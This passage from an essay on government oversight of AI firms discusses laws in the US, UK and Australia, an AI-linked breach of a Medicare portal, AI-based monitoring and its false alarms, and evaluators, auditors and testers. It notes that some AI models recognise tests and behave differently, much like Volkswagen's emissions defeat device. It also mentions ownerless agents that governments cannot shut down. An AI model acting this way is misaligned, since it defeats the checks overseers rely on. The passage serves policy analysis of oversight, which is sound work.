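In the United States, Illinois has passed a law on auditing AI developers, although Congress could override it. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating leading AI firms. It can force companies to hand over documents and can sue them for unfair or deceptive conduct. But officials mostly learn about the past from such an investigation, and it doesn't give them a standing right to inspect new models.

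Six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026 with President Trump, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. The promises might still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission has sued companies for breaking public promises about privacy. It could try the same argument against a firm that claimed to have auditors and then kept them out.

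Britain has a government body that knows how to test models but has few powers to make companies cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists gaps in British law, including access to models, independent verification of safety claims, incident reporting and a power to stop systems. The last gap matters as much as the others, because without that power an inspector could identify a dangerous system but not stop it.

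The AI Security Institute, which tests AI for the government, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also called itself "highly uncertain", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). Burnham wants an international agreement on oversight, but the summit where he hopes to reach one isn't until November 2027, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports. A British bill would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, but that wouldn't have helped in the Medicare case, because the victim didn't know about the attack.

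Australia plans to go further. In November it announced a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or for reporting incidents too slowly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations it has accepted only ask officials to consider a reporting rule. For now, companies decide whether to tell the government about incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a reporting law. Such a law could be very useful, but because both companies support it, passing it would be little evidence that Australia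 could impose a rule they opposed.

Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, doubts that laws of this kind can work. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that autonomous AI increasingly falls outside the categories of legal and illegal. An AI agent isn't a legal person, courts can't easily say what it intended, and punishment doesn't deter it. Veitch also points to agents that can control money and computing power while running on blockchains, which are networks of computers with no single owner, so a government that wanted to stop such an agent would have nobody to give the order to.

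A law can punish the company without deciding what the agent intended, which weakens the first part of his argument. Australia is considering an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The law has long treated the owners of dangerous animals in roughly this way. Agents without an owner are a harder problem. They still need chips and electricity, so a state could pursue the suppliers, but it would first have to find out where the agents were running.

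Veitch also quotes Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, on a conflict of interest. Governments buy surveillance and security systems from companies they regulate, and they don't want to reveal how those systems work. A ministry may therefore help a supplier withhold information that another part of the government needs.

### What officials still know

Governments once had much better data than private companies and more skill in using it. Political scientist Henry Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* that this has reversed. Companies now hold far more data than the state and own the best tools for analysing it. Governments have also contracted out so much work that they struggle to do even basic things without help. Some contractors know an agency's systems so well that the agency can hardly replace them, which gives them power whether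 or not they use it. Farrell thinks this makes it very hard for a president to privatise the government's work while tightening his control over it.

He wrote this early in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Pentagon has since managed to replace Claude. But replacing a supplier takes different knowledge from checking one. An agency with no engineers of its own could change AI firms every year and still have to rely on what each firm said about its systems.

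Services Australia had security staff who could check OpenAI's claim. They began testing it on a Monday and confirmed the flaw by Tuesday. But almost 36 hours passed before anyone dealt with OpenAI's message, which had gone to an inbox for tips from the public that staff checked once a day. An official audit in 2024 had already rated the agency's handling of cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

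In May 2026 the Australian government told its agencies to fix basic security before buying the most advanced AI, which it said they didn't need to stay protected (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). That was good advice for the Medicare portal, because the system was old and Kwon himself said the break-in wasn't very sophisticated. The advice would be harder to defend if attacks came too fast for people to handle.

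Officials can also lose their skills gradually. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen across a whole economy. In its scenario, AI systems start by writing emails and doing administrative work, then run projects, departments and eventually supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Each step saves time or money, and anyone who refuses falls behind. People forget how to do the work themselves, until switching the systems off would be like switching off the electricity grid. The same happens in the armed forces, and people lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

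A hypothetical tax authority shows how a state could easily miss the loss of its ability to audit companies without AI. The authority has 200 inspectors who can do this work, and it needs 50 of them to keep basic audits going if the AI system fails. Every year 10 percent of them leave, and the authority doesn't replace them because the system does their work better. After five years it still has 118. In the fourteenth year the number falls below 50, and the authority can no longer keep basic audits going without the system, even though fewer inspectors left that year than in any earlier year.

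The same example suggests a weakness in the argument. The authority could have kept 60 inspectors for the price of a few salaries. Hendrycks and colleagues explain persuasively why a company under competitive pressure wouldn't pay for spare staff, but a tax authority has no competitor at home that could put it out of business. Their comparison with the grid is also less gloomy than they intend, because engineers routinely disconnect parts of the grid for repairs even though no country could live without electricity. A state that could switch off one AI system at a time would have much more control than one that could only switch off all of them or none.

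AI could restore some of this lost ability, or even give the state more than it had before. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two opposite dangers. AI could strengthen the state's surveillance and control until it became a "despotic Leviathan", or it could strengthen private groups so much that the state lost its legitimacy and its ability to govern, leaving an "absent Leviathan". The despotic kind would mainly threaten citizens, but the same surveillance could also help the state check AI firms. A tax inspector who could examine every transaction instead of a sample would be harder for them to fool than any inspector today.

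But even excellent AI won't help a state police firms unless officials act on what it finds. Bullock and colleagues cite a study of a government that used AI to detect fraudulent companies. Inspectors confirmed that the firms the system flagged didn't exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

### Checking AI with AI

Human inspectors couldn't read everything AI systems do. OpenAI's search for past incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data. If that were all plain text, reading it would take roughly 300 million people a year of full-time work. OpenAI uses its own models to help with the review, which requires about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's report on the hearing.

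Even a very accurate checking system can produce far more false alarms than officials have time to investigate. Suppose the AI systems in a ministry and its suppliers take a billion actions a day, and ten of those break the rules. The checking system catches 99 percent of real violations and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless actions. Officials then get about 100,000 alarms a day, of which about ten are real. If they investigate 500 of these at random, they will find one real violation about every twenty days. To do better, they need another system to rank the alarms, and whoever controls the ranking largely decides which alarms officials see.

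If the state rents its checking system from the firm it is checking, it can check faster but still depends on that firm. The firm may be able to see what the inspectors are looking for, and it can change the checking system overnight. Renting from a rival is better, since a rival would be glad to expose the firm's faults. But the rival might exaggerate them, and the state would depend on the rival instead.

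A checking system is independent to the extent that the checked firm can't switch it off, alter it or predict its tests. The state could achieve most of this independence by keeping another developer's model on its own computers, with staff who decide in secret what to test. It would also need records that the firm can't edit, such as readings from an electricity meter. If a data centre is supposed to be offline but still uses 400 megawatts, an inspector can tell that something is wrong without understanding the model. But the meter can't show whether a copy of the model is running in another country.

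Officials can test a system that checks for violations without trusting its supplier. They could plant 100 violations that only they know about and count how many the system reports. If it reports 90, they can estimate that it catches about 90% of violations of that kind, unless it can tell the planted ones from the real ones.

### Evaluators, auditors and government testers

Governments can have outsiders work inside an AI firm, require audits, or run their own tests on its models, but with each method they must still trust some of what the firm tells them.

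| Method | What it can reveal | What it leaves to the firm's word |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | What happens during training and internal use | Whether the evaluators see all the systems and records |
| Mandatory audits | Whether the firm followed the rules and reported incidents | Whether its records are complete |
| Government testing | What a model can do, on tests the firm hasn't seen | Whether the firm uses the same model, and whether it behaves the same way outside the test |

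Evaluators embedded in a company are best placed to notice something like the 2026 break-ins, because they are there while the tests run. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei included independent evaluators in his proposed principles for AI legislation. Without legislation, a company can still choose its evaluators and ask them to leave. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, argues in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain shouldn't need developers' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

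An evaluator working inside the company could still miss what its systems do. OpenAI's own staff presumably had better access to its records than any visitor would get, and they took nearly two months to find the Medicare break-in. An evaluator would have needed to be looking for that kind of behaviour and to have an alarm to direct her to it.

One advantage of audits is that the law can penalise a firm for lying to an auditor. They are less useful when the auditor works from documents that the firm supplies. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about ten years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. An auditor of an AI firm could have the same trouble when the firm says it has searched its records and found nothing. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and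 hadn't found any case like OpenAI's. That may well be true, but the inquiry couldn't check it. An auditor could draw her own sample of the transcripts and search it with her own tools, though she would still need to know that the firm hadn't left any out.

A government that tests a model directly does not have to rely on the firm's account of it. The main weakness of testing is that a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. American regulators passed the cars for years. The deception began to come to light when researchers measured exhaust fumes on ordinary roads. Some AI models can also recognise a test, so testers should examine models in normal use as well as in the laboratory. They also need to confirm that the model they tested is the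 one the firm runs.

The methods work better together. Government testers can find a dangerous ability, embedded evaluators can watch for its use, and auditors can check whether the firm reported it. All three would fail in the same way if they relied on records the firm's own AI had written.

Nuclear regulation shows how such checks could depend less on goodwill. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating nuclear plants and moves them after seven years at most, so they don't get too close to the staff. Plant owners pay for most of this through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or remove the inspectors. A government could fund the inspection of AI firms in the same way. It would still have to recruit people who understood the systems, probably from the firms they would inspect.
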